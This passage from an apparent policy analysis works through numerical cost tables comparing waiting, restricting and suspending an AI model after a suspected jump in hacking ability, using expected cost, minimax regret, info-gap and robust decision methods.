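The quality of the test matters more. If the testers tell the weaker models roughly where the flaw is, those models might succeed 50% of the time even if there was a jump. In that case, success lowers the probability of a jump only to 10.5%, and failure raises it to 51%. The targeted restriction is the cheapest response either way, so the test is worth nothing. A test has value only if some possible result would change the decision. A regulator can check this before paying for a test by asking what it would do after each result.

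### Minimax regret and repeated false alarms

The best response is waiting if there was no jump and full suspension if there was. Subtracting the cost of the best response in each case gives the regrets:

| Response | Regret if no jump | Regret if jump | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Targeted restriction | 8 | 20 | 20 |
| Full suspension | 40 | 0 | 40 |

Minimax regret therefore leads to the targeted restriction, which also has the lowest expected cost if the chance of a jump is 17%. But the rule ignores probability, so it leads to the same restriction even if the chance is only 1%. The restriction then has an expected cost of 8.2, compared with 1 for waiting.

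On average, one in 100 such incidents would involve a jump. Over 100 incidents, waiting every time would lead to a loss of about 100 units. Restricting every time would reduce the loss from the jump from 100 units to 30, but the 99 false alarms would add 792, for a total of 822. The difference is about 7 units per incident, which may seem reasonable in a single case to avoid a possible loss of 100. Restricting every time would lead to a smaller total loss only if at least 11 of the 100 incidents involved a jump.

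A regulator could partly solve this by applying minimax regret to all 100 incidents together. If it were sure that no more than ten of them involved jumps, it would wait every time under this rule. But that limit is information about how often jumps occur, and minimax regret is meant to work without such information.

*Responsible Precautions for Uncertain Environmental Risks* argues that much of the pressure to regulate comes from public reactions to publicised threats, many of them improbable. Experts may not resist that pressure. According to a National Academies publication, risk analysts tend to consider a false assurance of safety far worse than a false alarm. The publication cites Talbot Page's 1978 argument that regulators should balance the social costs of both. Page's approach still allows for caution, since a missed danger can easily cost ten times as much as a false alarm, but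 someone has to estimate the cost of the false alarms. Sommer (2004) paid particular attention to that cost in a study of asteroid impacts, another very unlikely danger with enormous stakes.

The 792 units also exclude any loss of trust. If companies and customers stop taking restrictions seriously after several false alarms, the next restriction will prevent less harm. Suppose a jump under a restriction then causes a loss of 60 units instead of 30. The restriction is worthwhile only above a probability of about 17%, instead of 10%, so it is barely justified in the original example.

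### How wrong can a 5% estimate be?

For an info-gap analysis, suppose the regulator distrusts the likelihood ratio of 4 and keeps 5% as its best estimate. It sets a limit, C, on the expected cost and calculates how far the true probability, p, could rise above 5% before each response exceeds that limit. Waiting is acceptable if p is at most C ÷ 100, and the targeted restriction is acceptable if p is at most (C − 8) ÷ 22.

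| Largest acceptable expected cost | Room for error if the regulator waits | Room for error with the targeted restriction |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 percentage points | None |
| 10 | 5 points | 4 points |
| 10.3 | 5 points | 5 points |
| 12 | 7 points | 13 points |
| 15 | 10 points | 27 points |
| 30 | 25 points | Any error |

Full suspension has an expected cost of 38.5 at the estimate, which exceeds every limit in the table. Waiting is more robust than the restriction if the limit is below 10.3, and less robust if it is above. This is the same preference reversal as in the moth analysis, and it occurs at a probability of 10.3%, where the two responses have the same expected cost. Info-gap analysis therefore gives the same threshold as the expected-cost calculation. The cost limit and the percentage are both 10.3 only because waiting costs 100 units if there was a jump.

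The method does show how much room there is for error. If the limit is 15 and the regulator's experts give estimates from 1% to 30%, the restriction stays within the limit at every estimate, while waiting exceeds it at any estimate above 15%. The experts don't have to agree, and the regulator doesn't have to decide which estimates are more credible.

The starting estimate still matters. If the regulator accepts the report's details and starts from 17%, waiting already costs 17.4 and the restriction is at least as robust as waiting at every limit, so the reversal disappears. With the same method, costs and limit of 9, an official who started from 5% would wait, while one who started from 17% would find that no response met the limit.

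### Varying the harm from waiting

The least certain number in the example is probably the 100 units of harm if there was a jump and the regulator waited. An RDM analysis would vary this figure along with the probability. If the loss from waiting is L, the restriction costs more than waiting when

p < 8 ÷ (L − 22)

as long as L is above 35. At lower values, the restriction is never the cheapest response. When p is above 0.62, full suspension is cheaper than the restriction whatever L is. The table shows the cheapest response in 20 combinations.

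| Loss from waiting if there was a jump | p = 1% | p = 5% | p = 17% | p = 40% | p = 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Wait | Wait | Wait | Restrict | Suspend |
| 100 | Wait | Wait | Restrict | Restrict | Suspend |
| 200 | Wait | Restrict | Restrict | Restrict | Suspend |
| 1,000 | Restrict | Restrict | Restrict | Restrict | Suspend |

The table helps identify what a disagreement is about. Two officials who both put the probability at 5% can still disagree about whether to restrict the model if one expects a loss of 100 and the other a loss of 200. To settle that, they would need evidence about how much damage attackers could do with the model, rather than more tests of its hacking ability.

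Counting the cells in which each option has the lowest expected cost is less informative. The restriction is lowest in ten, waiting in six and suspension in four. But if someone splits the restriction into two nearly identical versions, each might be lowest in only five, and waiting would then come first with six. Mogensen and Thorstad describe this kind of vote-splitting. A fixed limit on expected cost avoids it. With a limit of 20, the restriction passes in 16 of the 20 cells, however many versions of it are listed.

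The table also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the loss from a jump stays at 30 under a restriction and 10 under a suspension, even when the loss from waiting would be 1,000. If an ability is that dangerous, more harm will probably get through a restriction as well. Suppose a restriction lets through 30% of the harm and a suspension 10%, whatever the total. Nothing changes when L is 100. When L is 1,000, suspension has the lowest expected loss starting at a probability of 14%, instead of 62%. People who fear a catastrophe and people who expect moderate damage may therefore disagree about suspension even if they agree about the probability.

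### Adding the test to the plan

An RDM analyst would next try to improve the options, most obviously by combining a short restriction with the test. The regulator restricts the model for a week while testers try the same task on weaker models. The regulator then lifts the restriction if the weaker models succeed, or suspends the restricted model if they fail.

Suppose the original restriction lasts about two months, so that a week of it costs roughly an eighth as much, or 1 unit if there was no jump and 4 if there was. The expected costs of the new plan are then:

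- if there was no jump, 1 for the week plus a 10% chance of an unnecessary suspension costing 40, which makes 5;
- if there was a jump, 4 for the week, a 90% chance of a suspension costing 10 and a 10% chance of a mistaken release costing 100, which makes 23.

On average, the new plan costs less than the two-month restriction whether or not there was a jump, so nobody who accepts these figures has a reason to prefer the longer restriction. Its largest regret is 13 instead of 20, and at a 17% probability of a jump, its expected cost is 8.1 instead of 11.8. In the info-gap analysis that starts from 5%, it is more robust than waiting at any limit above 6.1. It has the lowest expected cost of all the responses for probabilities between 6% and 73%, so the methods now agree over a much wider range than before. They still disagree when a jump is very unlikely. At 1%, minimax regret leads to the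 new plan, which would cost 518 units over 100 incidents, compared with 100 for waiting.

Improving the plan therefore matters more in this example than choosing the right method, which supports Lempert and Collins's finding about having enough options. But the improvement depends on a good test. If the testers give hints and weaker models succeed half the time even after a real jump, the regulator would often lift the restriction by mistake, and the plan would cost 59 units in the case where there was a jump. At a 17% chance of a jump, its expected cost is then 14.4, which is worse than restricting the model for two months without a test. The plan is better than the longer restriction only if weaker models would succeed less than about a third of the time after a real jump.

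The regulator should set the test conditions along with the trigger. Weaker models should get the same tools, number of attempts and hints that the new model had. If the company chooses the conditions after seeing the first results, it can make weaker models look more capable by helping them more.

### How much depends on the invented costs

The probability thresholds all depend on the relative sizes of the costs, so multiplying every cost by ten would leave them unchanged. Suppose a full suspension cost 15 units when there was no jump, instead of 40. It would then have a lower expected cost than the two-month restriction at any probability above 26%, rather than only above 62%. Minimax regret would also lead to suspension, since its largest regret would be 15 and the restriction's would still be 20.

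In real cases, some suspensions are much more disruptive than others. Suspending Fable 5 was very disruptive, while pausing an internal test, as OpenAI's staff could have done on June 27, affects hardly anyone outside the company. The same evidence can therefore justify stopping a test but not withdrawing a product.

How much the test with weaker models changes the probability of a jump depends on the test's error rates, not on the costs. A regulator can therefore judge how informative the test is before anyone agrees on the costs.

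Someone still has to supply the costs, and the people who know most about them often have an interest in the decision. A company knows best how much a restriction would cost it. If it persuades the regulator that the targeted restriction costs 16 units instead of 8 when there was no jump, the threshold for restricting rises from 10% to 19%. Waiting would then have the lowest expected cost of the three original responses, even though the evidence about the model had not changed.
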